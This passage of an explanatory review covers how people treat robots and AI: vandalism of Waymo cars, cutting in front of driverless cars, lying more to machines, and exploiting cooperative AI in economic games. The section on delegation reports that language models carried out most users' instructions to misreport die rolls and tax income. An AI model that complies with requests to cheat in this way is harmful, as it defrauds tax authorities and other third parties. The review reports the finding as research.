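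People have also attacked Waymo's driverless taxis. *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026) reports an arrest in July after a midday attack on one of the cars. *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* (Stumpf, 2026) reports that Denver police suspect one man of egging Waymo cars about 30 times since the service began there in September. He allegedly blocked some of them first with his own car and traffic cones. The district attorney's office said it didn't believe there had been a crime, because the eggs caused no damage. Waymo disagrees and says it has had to take cars out of service and pay up to $2,000 for cleaning.

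Attacks on driverless cars cost the operator money, and there may also be a passenger inside. Barmann (2026) reports in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* that two people smashed the windscreen of a stationary Waymo car in San Francisco while a passenger sat in the front. A human driver might have driven away, but the passenger was stuck for about ten minutes, unable to sound the horn or get customer service to move the car, and thought his life was in danger.

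News reports can't show how common such attacks are, because journalists write about attacks on robots and not about the thousands of uneventful deliveries. Waymo's cars drive about four million miles a week, according to Stumpf. One suspect accounts for all 30 of the Denver eggings. People also vandalise ordinary cars, and none of these reports compares that rate with the rate for driverless cars.

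Some of the people in these reports seem to have attacked or obstructed machines because they object to them, not because they hold themselves to a lower standard when dealing with machines. The Denver suspect's car belongs to a company that leases vehicles to a rival ride service, according to Police1's *Man has trapped Waymos in cones and egged them 30+ times* (2026). This suggests a commercial grievance but doesn't prove it.

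Police in Philadelphia arrested a 78-year-old retired professor who had made a habit of standing in front of delivery robots (Sottile, 2026, *This retired professor was arrested for blocking a delivery robot*). *78-Year-Old Woman Hauled Off In Handcuffs After Blocking Delivery Robot* (Wilkins, 2026) describes her action as a peaceful stand against the robots taking over her neighbourhood. Protesters block lorries and building sites for similar reasons, so blocking a robot need not show discourtesy toward it.

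### Cutting in front of driverless cars

Drivers can treat a driverless car worse than a human driver without damaging it, for instance by cutting in front of it. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou looked for this in recordings from Waymo cars in American traffic (*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, 2026). They found 706 cases of a human driver changing lanes directly in front of the Waymo car and 3,172 of a driver doing the same to another human-driven vehicle nearby.

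The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of the Waymo car and 9.57 metres in front of a human-driven one. Vehicles in the Waymo comparison were generally travelling faster, but the difference remained when the researchers compared cases at similar speeds (7.51 against 9.25 metres). However, gaps under five metres were less common in front of the Waymo car (9.1%) than in front of human-driven cars (14.4%).

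Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that some drivers exploit a car that won't speed up or sound its horn to keep them out. Other drivers may simply trust it to brake smoothly, which would make a shorter gap reasonable rather than inconsiderate. The Waymo car also leaves more space in front of it than human drivers do, which may make it easier to move in. In 91.4% of the cut-ins, the Waymo car was not closing in on the vehicle that had moved in front, so many of the short gaps posed no immediate danger. The recordings don't show what the drivers were thinking, so we can't tell from them how far each explanation applies.

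Experiments provide better evidence of exploitation. In a field experiment by Soni and colleagues (2022), cited by Alhuraish and colleagues, drivers accepted smaller gaps and followed more closely when they dealt with an automated vehicle. Soni and colleagues attributed this to drivers taking advantage of its defensive style. *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) found in an online driving experiment that people bullied a self-driving car over right of way. They repeated this much less often when the car adapted its driving to punish them. This suggests that at least some of the bullying depended on its going unpunished, although bullying a simulated car carries no risk of a real crash.

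Pedestrians may have even more reason to take advantage, since they normally wait partly because a driver might not stop. Millard-Ball (2018) used game theory to argue that if a car always yields, people around it do best by always going first. This is a prediction rather than an observation, and it would also apply to a human driver who always gave way.

### Distress at seeing a robot mistreated

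Many people dislike watching others mistreat robots. In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) showed 201 participants one of three videos, each about 35 seconds long. In the first, a person broke the legs off a spider-like robot one by one. In the second, people kicked and pushed a two-legged robot until it fell over. In the third, people hit, shoved and taunted a humanoid robot.

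Participants reported more anger after watching the two-legged robot (4.19 on average) or the humanoid (4.12) than after watching the spider (3.04). They also reported more guilt about the two-legged robot than about the spider, but the difference between the humanoid and the spider was not statistically significant. Webcam software that analysed their faces detected clearly more anger only for the two-legged robot.

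The robots differed both in how much they resembled people and in how they were abused. Kicking a robot that keeps falling over may upset people more than dismantling one, whatever the robots look like. Nobody watched the same robots without abuse, so we can't tell from the ratings exactly how much of the anger came from the mistreatment.

One participant dismissed the damage to the robot spider because it "can't feel any pain, so it's no big deal", while another felt sad for it despite believing that it had no feelings. People can therefore feel distress about a robot without thinking that it is suffering. Similarly, Lazebnik and colleagues found that people stayed polite for longer to a chatbot with a picture of a human face.

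The distress is probably weaker than it would be for a human victim. Yang and colleagues cite brain-imaging research in which people responded in similar ways to violence against robots and humans, but much more strongly when the victim was human. An earlier study, *This robot stinks!* (2017), found that observers judged the mistreatment of a humanoid robot differently from that of a computer and could see the robot as a victim. The study had no human victim for comparison and couldn't establish whether observers thought the mistreatment was acceptable.

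Some people step in when they see someone attack a robot, but disliking a video doesn't show that a person would do so, or that they would never kick a robot themselves. The Business Times describes a 28-year-old man in Los Angeles who found a delivery robot lying face down and set it back on its wheels, as he had done for others before. Three hours later he saw a pedestrian kicking the same robot and tried to stop him. The pedestrian crouched to look into its LED eyes, said "You suck", and kicked it again.

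## Do people lie and cheat more when a machine is listening?

Successful lies go undetected, so researchers measure dishonesty with tasks in which they know what honest answers would look like. Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche (2018), in *Honesty in the Digital Age*, asked students in Zurich to toss a coin ten times, usually at home, and paid them 2 Swiss francs (about $2) for every winning toss they reported. A table showed whether heads or tails would win on each toss. Nobody watched, so a student could claim ten wins and collect 20 francs with no risk of detection.

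A fair coin wins half the time. Suppose students report all their winning tosses truthfully and also claim a win on a share *m* of their losing tosses. The share of wins they report, *p*, will then be

*p* = ½ + ½*m*, which gives *m* = 2*p* − 1.

If a group reports 62% wins, for example, about 50 of every 100 tosses really won, and the other 12 reported wins must come from the 50 that lost. The group has misreported 12/50, or 24%, of its losing tosses. The formula assumes that nobody reports a win as a loss, which would only cost them money. It works only for groups, because a student who reports eight wins may just have been lucky.

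### A human voice with no human behind it

The first experiment had 468 students, who reported their tosses in one of four ways. Some called an experimenter on Skype without video, some typed to an experimenter in a Skype chat, and some filled in an online form. The rest called an automated system that used recordings of the experimenters' own voices. These are the estimated shares of losing tosses that they misreported:

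| | In writing | By voice |
|---|---|---|
| **To a person** | 11.8% (chat) | 7.6% (call) |
| **To a machine** | 23.4% (online form) | 20.2% (automated voice) |

Students cheated about three times as much on the form as in a call. In a call, the student speaks instead of typing and a person listens, so either difference could explain the gap. The chat condition separated the two by having students type to a person. These students cheated significantly less than those who used the form and not significantly more than those who called, so cheating depended mainly on whether a person received the report.

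The results for the automated voice suggest the same thing. Students who used it reported 60.1% wins, close to the figure for the form, even though they heard the same voices as students who called an experimenter. A recording sounds human but can't form an opinion of the caller. The cheating estimates are fairly rough because the formula doubles the uncertainty in the reported win rate. The 95% confidence interval for cheating runs from about 11% to 29% with the automated voice, and from about 1% to 15% for students who called a person in the same year.

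These percentages are shares of losing tosses that students misreported, not shares of students who cheated. A University of Michigan School of Information news item, *Cohn* (2022), says that 9% of those who reported to a person cheated, as did 22% of those who reported to a machine. But those numbers match the shares of losing tosses misreported, averaged over the two human and the two machine conditions. The share of students who cheated was probably higher, because many cheats seem to have added only a few wins. If every cheat on the form had claimed ten wins, about 24% of the students who used it in the first year would have done so, but only 7% did.

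Maréchal and colleagues think the difference comes from social-image concern, the wish to look good, or not to look bad, to someone who can judge you. A student who claims nine wins to a stranger on the phone may worry about seeming dishonest, even if the stranger can't prove anything. If this is right, a human listener should mainly discourage implausible claims. An honest student has a 5.5% chance of getting eight or more wins. That many were claimed by 8.4% of students who reported to a person and 20.9% of those who reported to a machine. Claims of six or seven wins, which look much less suspicious, were about equally common in both groups.

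Fear of punishment explains the results less well. The experimenters knew every student's name in all four conditions and promised not to question anybody's results. Students who described themselves as cautious about risk did not cheat significantly less than others, and a person's presence did not affect them significantly more.

The researchers also asked 156 people online to imagine taking part in the experiment. These people expected to care much less about the experimenter's opinion if they reported to the automated voice. They predicted that the real students had 7.3 wins with the automated voice and 5.9 in a call. The real averages in the year that included both were 6.0 and 5.4. People guessed the direction correctly but predicted a gap more than twice as large as the real one.

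### Who chooses the machine

Customers can often choose between calling a company and filling in a form. In a second experiment, Maréchal and colleagues had 380 new students toss ten coins and report the results on a form, then choose whether to report another ten by form or by calling an experimenter. About half (50.5%) chose the call.

Students who had claimed more wins in the first round were more likely to choose the form, by 3.8 percentage points for each extra win. Since honest students rarely get very high scores, this suggests that people inclined to cheat prefer to do it where no person is listening. Companies may therefore see more fraud through automated channels even if the channel itself changes nobody's behaviour, because customers usually pick their own channel. The first experiment ruled out this self-selection by assigning channels at random.

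Maréchal and colleagues suggest that firms could use this choice to decide which claims to investigate. It would be a weak clue, because they estimate that about 65% of students who claimed ten wins would choose the form, but so would about 46% of those who claimed five, the most likely honest result. People also choose forms because they are shy, busy or making a claim late at night.

The researchers collected the data for the first experiment in 2013 and 2014, long before current language models. Their machines were a web page and a set of recordings, and neither could respond to an unusual result such as ten wins out of ten. A language model can ask a follow-up question and react to the answer, so it might make people feel more judged.

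*Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* cites experiments in which people cheated less in the presence of a robot (Petisca and colleagues, 2022) or a digital avatar (Mol and colleagues, 2020) than when they were alone, provided the machine showed signs of being aware of the situation, even if it could not intervene. The coin-toss experiment instead compared a machine with a person, so a machine may discourage some cheating, but less than a human would.

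### Chatbots and online forms

In *Would I lie to you?*, Biener and Waeber (2024) had participants privately see the result of a random draw that determined their pay, then report it to a chatbot or a person. The researchers also varied how much the other party showed signs of agency, the ability to think and act for itself. Signs of agency made people more honest with a human but not with a chatbot. When both showed such signs, people were more honest with the human.

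This agrees with the coin tosses, but the results for online forms do not. Biener and Waeber found that people were as honest on a standard form as in a chat with a person. Students in Zurich, however, misreported about twice as many losing tosses on a form as in a chat. The absence of a person does not always lead to more cheating. Perhaps people see a plain form as official and a chat with a bot as a game, but neither experiment tests this.

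Maréchal and colleagues also cite two earlier studies, by Abeler and colleagues (2014) and Conrads and Lotz (2015), which found no significant difference in honesty between telephone and computer. They object that those studies changed the medium and the presence of a person at the same time. That can't explain the different results, because Maréchal and colleagues' own comparison between the call and the form also changes both, and it shows the largest gap.

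The chatbot results are also older than their publication date suggests. Biener and Waeber described work of this kind in *Man vs. Machine* (2020), two years before ChatGPT appeared, and found that people were least honest with a conversational agent that could not demonstrate agency. People may respond differently to a chatbot that converses fluently.

### When the machine can catch a lie

In the coin-toss experiment, nobody could discover a lie, whereas insurers and tax offices do check some claims. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* reports an experiment with 170 German students in which either a person or a simple algorithm decided whether to check a report and whether to penalise a false one.

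Each student drew a card numbered from one to six and reported the number on a computer. One student per session won €15 times the number they reported. The researchers had secretly put a 2 on 95 of the 100 cards, so nearly everyone drew a 2. This let the researchers identify individual liars, which coin tosses don't allow.

Higher reports raised the chance of a check, and bigger exaggerations raised the chance of a penalty after a check. A student who drew a 2 and reported a 6 had a 6/10 chance of being checked and, if checked, a 4/6 chance of a penalty, so the overall risk of a penalty was 40%. The penalty cut the prize from €90 to €15. If that student won the draw, lying would bring €60 on average (0.6 × €90 + 0.4 × €15), compared with €30 for telling the truth.

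Some students knew these rules, while others knew only that a person or a machine would make the decisions:

| Checker | Rules | Honest | Exaggerated, but not fully | Reported a 6 falsely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Known | 52.1% | 35.4% | 12.5% |
| Machine | Known | 51.2% | 39.0% | 9.7% |
| Person | Hidden | 60.5% | 18.6% | 20.9% |
| Machine | Hidden | 42.1% | 10.5% | 47.4% |

Students lied about as much to the machine as to the person when they knew the rules, but when the rules were hidden, more than twice as many told the biggest possible lie to the machine. The share who lied at all did not differ significantly between the four groups, so the evidence is for a difference in the size of the lies. This evidence is modest because each group had 38 to 48 students and only some of them lied.

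When students know the rules, the report may become a gamble with the same odds whether a person or a machine runs it. With hidden rules, they had to guess the odds, and they lied more to the machine. Most students thought that people make more mistakes than machines do, which should have made the machine seem riskier to deceive. The researchers think concern about social image is a likelier explanation for the extra lying than an expectation that the machine would miss more lies. The comparison may understate the effect of this concern, because a human experimenter still looked at the winner's card when the algorithm was in charge.

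### Tax returns and customer complaints

Most experiments on tax have found that people are less honest with machines. In *Evading the algorithm*, Mutzner, Oberhauser and colleagues (2023) had 300 people play repeated rounds of a game in which they could evade tax and an inspector could check them. The researchers varied whether participants believed the inspector was a person, a simple algorithm or a complex AI. People evaded more tax with the automated inspectors than with the human one. After they had experienced different inspectors, they evaded less with the "complex AI" than with the "simple algorithm".

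Choices in this game depend on more than honesty, because participants also had to predict what the inspector would do. Neither side has a single best move, since a taxpayer who always evades is worth inspecting every time, but there is no reason to evade if the inspector always inspects. Some participants may have evaded more because they thought they could outguess a computer. The difference between the two automated inspectors could have a similar explanation, if people expected a complex AI to be harder to outguess.

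In *Does machine interaction encourage tax compliance?*, Murakami and Taguchi also found that people complied less with a computer auditor than with a human one. The human auditor was another participant, so people may have been thinking about that person as well as the tax.

People preparing a tax return face a simpler choice. In an example from Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend new research, an accountant asks whether you had any income that didn't appear on the official forms, and you know you had $5,000. In an experiment with 211 taxpayers, LaMothe and Bobek (2020) found that people were more willing to lie to tax software than to a human tax professional. They linked this both to a weaker sense of someone being present and to a belief that the lie was harder to detect. However, they measured willingness to lie, and the difference in actual lying may be smaller, because people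 who imagined the coin-toss experiment greatly overestimated how much difference a machine would make.

Evidence from customer service is mixed. Baker (2026), in *The Impact of AI Service Workers on Opportunistic Complaint Behavior*, found that customers were more likely to exaggerate complaints to an AI agent than to an employee. Judgements about how wrong it was to exaggerate explained the difference, but the perceived risk of being caught did not. But the food-delivery experiments and the later laptop study by Espartel and colleagues gave no clear sign that people take more advantage of a declared chatbot than of an employee.

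Overall, people seem to lie for money more to machines than to people, but the effect is less consistent than the threefold difference in the coin-toss experiment suggests. The gap shrank or disappeared when people knew exactly how a machine would check them, and in some experiments where nothing was checked.

### Lying for money and lying to look good

People also lie to impress others or avoid embarrassment, as when they tell a dentist that they floss every day. In experiments that separated these lies from lies told for material gain, consumers lied more for gain to an AI agent than to a human, but less to make themselves look good. The experiments linked the first result to moral disengagement, meaning that people found it easier to excuse the lie to themselves. They linked the second to a belief that AI has less capacity for emotion, which would give people less reason to try to impress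 it.

People's concern for how they look to others can explain both results. Someone who pads an insurance claim wants money but doesn't want to look like a cheat, and that worry holds them back less when a machine handles the claim. Someone who exaggerates how often they floss wants the dentist's approval, so they have much less reason to lie to a machine. The coin-toss experiment could show only the first effect, because lying earned students money but made them look less honest.

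Whether people lie more or less to a machine therefore depends on why they are lying, and they often have more than one motive. An applicant for life insurance who understates how much they drink may want both a lower premium and to make a better impression. A machine would strengthen the first temptation and weaken the second. The effect also depends on who will see the answer later. A job candidate still has good reason to impress an AI interviewer if a manager will read the transcript.

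The same reasoning suggests that people should admit embarrassing facts more readily to a computer. This would be useful in medicine, where a patient who hides a drinking problem may get the wrong treatment. But PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* reports a small experiment in which 22 participants disclosed more to a chatbot introduced as human, even though they knew it wasn't. A human introduction may make a conversation feel warmer, and people may open up to a warm listener as well as to one that can't judge them.

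The result is only suggestive because the study had just 22 people and short conversations. It also measured how much people disclosed rather than how truthful they were. A person can talk at length about their feelings and still lie about how much they drink. To test truthfulness, researchers would need to check answers against evidence such as medical records, or at least ask about the same embarrassing fact in both conditions.

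### Lying through a machine

In all the cases described so far, people lie to a machine. They can also have a machine lie for them, for instance by asking an AI agent to fill in a tax return "as favourably as possible". The false report may then go to a human, and delegating the lie may make the liar feel less responsible for it.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, ran 13 experiments on this. In the first, 597 people saw ten die rolls and earned between one and six cents for each, depending on the number reported. Some reported the numbers themselves. The others delegated the reports to a simple program and gave it instructions in one of three ways:

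| How people reported | Approximate share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | 15% |

People who cheated by writing rules had to spell out the lie, for example by telling the program to report a six when the roll was a two. People using the dial could ask for more profit and leave the program to work out how to get it. Köbis and colleagues think this let people cheat without seeing themselves as cheats. The dial also offered several settings short of full accuracy, which may have made it more tempting to cheat a little. But the main results held when the researchers analysed the numbers reported instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest, and when they changed the labels on the dial. The results were also very similar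 in a second experiment, in which people could choose whether to delegate.

People still asked machines for about as much cheating as they asked of other people. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between instructions for a human and for an AI. In a later tax game, people asked the AI to declare slightly less of their income (82.9%, against 85.0% for a human). Some instructions left room for denial. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* quotes a participant who told the AI to do the right thing, then added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

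The difference in compliance was larger. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of instructions to cheat fully, even though the researchers paid them to comply. The language models carried out about 95% in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax game. Newer models have since replaced all four that were tested (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), so these rates are a poor guide to how current agents would respond.

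Köbis and colleagues also added warnings to the models' instructions. An explicit ban on misreporting the particular figures, placed at the end of the user's message, worked better than a general reminder that dishonesty is unfair. An operator could add such a ban automatically, but would need to write a new one for every kind of task in which a user might want to cheat.

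## Do people take advantage of machines that cooperate?

People can exploit a machine without lying to it, by accepting its cooperation and giving nothing back. Karpus and colleagues designed their 2021 experiments to distinguish this exploitation from distrust. They recruited 1,975 Americans from an online labour market, had each play one game with either a person or an AI, and asked most of them to predict what their partner would do.

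### Four games with a person or an AI

In the Trust game, first players trusted an AI about as often as they trusted a human (78% and 74%). Second players could return that trust or keep 100 points for themselves. They returned a human's trust 75% of the time but an AI's only 34% of the time.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 49% of people cooperated with a human and 36% with an AI. Two further games, Chicken and Stag Hunt, change the payoffs. The player's own points come first in each cell:

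| | Both cooperate | Only the player cooperates | Only the player defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | 70, 70 | 0, 100 | 100, 0 | 30, 30 |
| **Chicken** | 70, 70 | 20, 100 | 100, 20 | 0, 0 |
| **Stag Hunt** | 100, 100 | 0, 50 | 50, 0 | 50, 50 |

Chicken is like two drivers heading for the same narrow gap. A driver who pushes on (defects) does best if the other gives way (cooperates), but if both push on, neither gets anything. If the partner cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating earns 70*p* + 20(1 − *p*) = 20 + 50*p* points on average and defecting earns 100*p*, so defecting earns more only when *p* is above 40%. A selfish player who distrusts the partner should therefore cooperate. If people distrusted the AI, they should have cooperated with it more than with a human, but they cooperated less (56% against 69%).

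Stag Hunt is named after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, while either can catch a hare alone. Cooperating earns 100 points if the partner also cooperates and nothing otherwise, while defecting always earns 50. Cooperating therefore earns more on average when the partner is more than 50% likely to cooperate, and a player can't gain by betraying a partner who cooperates. In this game, 86% of players cooperated with a human and 80% with an AI, a difference that was not statistically significant.

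These are the full results for the four games:

| | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI | Expected a human to cooperate | Expected an AI to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trust, first player** | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| **Trust, second player** | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| **Chicken** | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| **Stag Hunt** | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

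### Distrust and rivalry

In every game, people expected about as much cooperation from the AI as from a human. Expectations differed most in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but even there the difference explains little of why people cooperated less with the AI. If as many people had expected cooperation from the AI as from a human, cooperation with the AI would have risen only from about 36% to 38%, assuming people with the same expectation still behaved the same way. The gap came from people who expected their partner to cooperate, of whom 71% cooperated with a human and 54% with an AI. Among those who expected their partner to defect, 17% cooperated with a human and 16% with an AI.

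The results also don't look like ordinary prejudice against outsiders. Earlier research with the same games found that people cooperate less with members of other groups mainly because they expect less cooperation from them.

Some people might enjoy beating a machine. The Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken can't separate this motive from greed, because betraying a cooperative partner both earns more points and puts the player ahead. In Stag Hunt, a player who betrays a cooperative partner finishes 50 points ahead of them but earns 50 fewer points than by cooperating. Among people who expected their partner to cooperate, only seven of 79 defected against the AI and two of 82 against a human. Karpus and colleagues think even this small difference arose because people were less sure of their predictions about the AI.

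People who cooperated with the AI more often gave selfish reasons, while those who cooperated with a human more often mentioned the benefit to both. People can therefore cooperate with AI and humans at the same rate but for different reasons.

The evidence that people exploit cooperative machines is much stronger for the Trust game than for the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken. For the latter two, Karpus and colleagues used one-sided tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction. Two-sided tests would put both results just outside the usual 5% threshold for significance. The gap between second players in the Trust game is far too large to be chance. However, when Karpus and colleagues compared countries in 2025, they did not find such exploitation in Japan.

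### Betraying a kind partner

In the Trust game, the first player may trust the second only in the hope of earning 70 points instead of 30, not to do them a favour. This gives the second player a possible excuse for betraying the first. Karpus and colleagues designed a new game, called Reciprocity, to remove this excuse.

The first player can stop the game or pass. If they pass, the second player can also stop or pass. If the second player passes, the first player chooses between $1 each and $2 for themselves with nothing for the second player. Passing is therefore a kindness on the second player's part, since it brings them no more than stopping would and risks leaving them with nothing.

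Most first players passed at the start, whether their partner was a human (86%) or an AI (91%). When the partner was kind in return, they were about half as likely to share the money with an AI (22%) as with a human (43%). Most people exploited a kind partner in both cases.

Participants then rated their feelings, including guilt, from 0 to 6. Those who had kept all the money felt significantly less guilty if they had taken it from an AI rather than a human. This is unlikely to be because more callous people happened to be paired with the AI. More people betrayed the AI, so this group probably included some who would have shared with a human, and who might have been expected to feel guiltier than most. Because participants gave these ratings after they had acted, the ratings can't show whether the prospect of guilt affected their choices.

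### When a person receives the machine's money

Betraying a human in the Trust game costs that person $1.40, but in the original experiment the AI's points had no stated value to anyone. Betraying the AI raised the total that people took home from 70 points to 100. Karpus and colleagues acknowledge that exploiting a machine without feelings may often be the rational choice. Many people who betrayed the AI might have behaved differently if its points had been worth money to someone.

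To test this, the researchers told another group that the AI's earnings would go to the institution it represented. People still exploited it in the Trust game. In Chicken they cooperated more than before, which the researchers attributed partly to people exploiting the AI less and partly to people being more cautious and cooperative during the pandemic. Everyone in these later experiments faced an AI, so the researchers compared them with people who had played with humans a year earlier. An unnamed institution also attracts less sympathy than a person.

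In *Exploiting the machine* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025), an artificial agent played the Prisoner's Dilemma on behalf of a person. In single games, people were as likely to cooperate with the agent as with a human. When they played a fixed number of rounds, they cooperated less with the agent than with a human and were more likely to defect while expecting it to cooperate. This confirms that people can exploit a machine even when it plays for another person, but it only partly replicates the original study, which found exploitation in single games.

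Other experiments suggest that a human beneficiary does make people fairer. *Social Preferences Towards Humans And Machines* found that more than 160 earlier studies of cooperation with machines varied widely in what happened to the machine's earnings and what participants knew about it. In the paper's own experiment, with 1,198 people, participants were considerably more generous and more willing to return favours when they knew that a person would receive the machine's money than when they knew that nobody would. Some of the disagreement between studies of the machine penalty may therefore come from differences in what participants were told about the machine's earnings.

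Bargaining experiments have had more mixed results. Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, had 78 people in Osaka divide 100 points with another person or with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. One player made an offer, which the other could accept or counter, and the points lost value with each rejection. In a third group, a participant's pay had a 50% chance of depending on what an AI agent had won from somebody else, so points won by the AI could become another participant's earnings.

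| | Human partner | AI partner | AI partner, person may benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average opening offer made by people** | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| **Opening offers below 50 that people accepted** | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |

People offered the AI less than they offered a human, and this barely changed when a human might benefit from the offer to the AI, even though generosity now cost participants less because their own points counted towards their pay only half the time.

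The beneficiary had a much clearer effect on whether people accepted unfair offers. The AI nearly always opened by offering 40 points. Rejecting that offer could not earn the responder more, because points were worth only 40% as much to the responder in the second stage, where even all 100 would have been worth only 40. People who rejected the offer were probably punishing the AI, and they almost stopped doing so when the punishment could hurt a bystander. In that case, people accepted unfair offers more often than when a human made them, perhaps because the person who stood to lose had not made the offer.

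Each group had only 26 people, who each made repeated decisions, so these differences are less certain than if every offer had come from a different person. Fu and colleagues also did not state explicitly that the AI's points might go to another participant. People had to work this out from the payment rules, and those making offers may not have thought about it. Fu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Ozkes and colleagues (2024), in which people made one-off bargains and treated humans and algorithms much alike overall, but were more willing to give up money when an algorithm's earnings went to a person.

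### When ChatGPT decides for somebody

The largest of these experiments, reported in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), had 2,905 people play five games in which ChatGPT made some of the decisions for a real but anonymous participant, who kept the resulting money. *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* is an earlier version of the same study, so its results are not separate evidence.

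| | Human decided | ChatGPT decided |
|---|---|---|
| **Trusted the partner** | 74% | 62% |
| **Cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma** | 56% | 49% |
| **Cooperated in Stag Hunt** | 76% | 70% |

The second players in the Trust game also returned less money when ChatGPT had made the decision to trust them, but the average fell by only about 8%. In the 2021 study by Karpus and colleagues, the share who repaid the AI was less than half the share who repaid a human. We would expect this difference between the studies if some people are willing to betray a machine but not the person it acts for. The studies also differed in their payoffs, participants and AI, so who benefited may not explain the whole difference.

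Distrust also played a larger part here. People expected less kindness from ChatGPT than from a human and rated it less trustworthy. In Stag Hunt, where betrayal brings no gain, cooperation fell by six points, the same as in the 2021 study. The difference was statistically significant this time, with about 1,900 players rather than 205, so the earlier study may have been too small to detect a little distrust. The distrust was mostly unjustified. ChatGPT usually made cooperative and generous choices, and people cost both sides money by withholding trust (Petrova, 2026, *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games*).

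Dvorak and colleagues asked each person to make two decisions, one that would apply if a human had decided and one that would apply if ChatGPT had. Asking both questions together may have encouraged people to give different answers. Karpus and colleagues avoided this by giving each person only one partner.

People did not seem to punish others for letting a machine decide for them. They were about as generous when the other person had chosen to use ChatGPT as when the researchers had assigned it at random. When they didn't know whether a human or ChatGPT had decided, they behaved much as they did toward a human, even though they expected others to use ChatGPT.

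### After a conversation

The evidence against a machine penalty comes mainly from games in which people can talk to the machine. Anwar and Georgalos ran an experiment with 234 participants at two British universities. A single chat with GPT-5.2 before each repeated game raised cooperation from 49% to 84% of rounds, and chatting before every round raised it only slightly more, to 85%. Another group chatted before every round with a human partner and cooperated in 76% of rounds. The difference between the two groups that chatted every round fell just short of statistical significance, and it shrank to three percentage points over the last three of the seven games.

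The high rate of cooperation with the AI is weaker evidence of restraint than it seems, because a selfish person who understood the payoffs and how the AI responded to betrayal would also have cooperated. Each player earned 30 points per round if both cooperated and 17 if both defected, while a player who betrayed a cooperating partner earned 37. Each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another. Against a partner who defects in every round after a betrayal (a "grim trigger" strategy), steady cooperation therefore earns an average of 30/0.2 = 150 points over the whole game, while defecting from the start earns 37 + 17 × 0.8/0.2 = 105. GPT-5.2 often played close to this strategy. In silent games, it almost always punished a betrayal, and in roughly six cases out of ten it kept doing so until the game ended.

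Many people betrayed the model when they couldn't talk to it, but one chat before play made betrayal much less common. Cooperation broke down in 64% of games without a chat, and the human defected first in 99.6% of those. With a chat, cooperation broke down in 27% of games, and the human defected first in about four out of five of those.

Anwar and Georgalos also estimated the strategies people used. With chat before every round, about 40% of people paired with the AI played as though they would always cooperate, compared with 15% of those paired with a human. Tit-for-tat, copying the partner's last move, was the most common strategy with humans but did not appear with the AI. These estimates are uncertain because an unconditional cooperator and a tit-for-tat player behave identically until someone defects, and fewer than one in six rounds followed a defection when people played the AI with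 chat before every round.

The groups also differed in ways the researchers could not fully control. People who chatted with the AI played at Lancaster, while those who played in silence or chatted with a human played at Birmingham. Chats before each round lasted up to two minutes with the AI but 40 seconds with a human. Anwar and Georgalos think the two groups of students were comparable. The change of university is unlikely to explain a jump of 35 points, but it could more easily explain the eight-point difference between the AI and a human partner.

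The experiment included no games between humans without chat, so it also can't show whether talking removed a machine penalty or whether there never was one. An earlier experiment between humans used the same payoffs and found only 26% cooperation without chat. But players there saw a wrong report of their partner's move 10% of the time, which makes cooperation riskier, so the results of the two experiments aren't comparable.

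*When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2023) also found little difference in how people treated humans and machines that could talk. When the partner proposed cooperation and kept its word, about 60% to 80% of people did the same, whether the partner was a human or an AI. In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024), however, only agents built to be fair drew as much cooperation as humans did, even though the other agents could also promise to cooperate before play.

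### One machine in a group of people

*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* tested groups of three people and one computer player, which the researchers labelled either human or AI. In each of ten rounds, every player received 100 tokens and decided how many to put into a shared pot, which the researchers multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally. Each contributed token returned 0.375 tokens to every player, including the contributor, so contributing left the individual with fewer tokens but helped the group. Everyone finished the round with 150 tokens if all contributed fully and 100 if nobody did.

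The label made almost no difference to how much the 236 participants contributed. The averages differed by 0.4 tokens, and the researchers could rule out a difference larger than five. Under both labels, people gave more when the others had given more in the previous round, and contributions slowly fell.

This is better evidence than a non-significant result alone, but the game gave people little opportunity to treat the machine differently. Participants saw only the group's total and couldn't tell who had given what. The computer player gave everything in some groups and nothing in others, and even that made no significant difference, so its label was unlikely to make one.

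They also couldn't exploit the machine alone, because keeping a token took 0.375 tokens from each of their three partners, two of whom were human. Still, the result counts against the idea that people give in proportion to the number of humans who benefit. If they did, labelling one of the three partners as an AI should have cut contributions by a third, or about 14 tokens, and the experiment was precise enough to detect a drop of that size.

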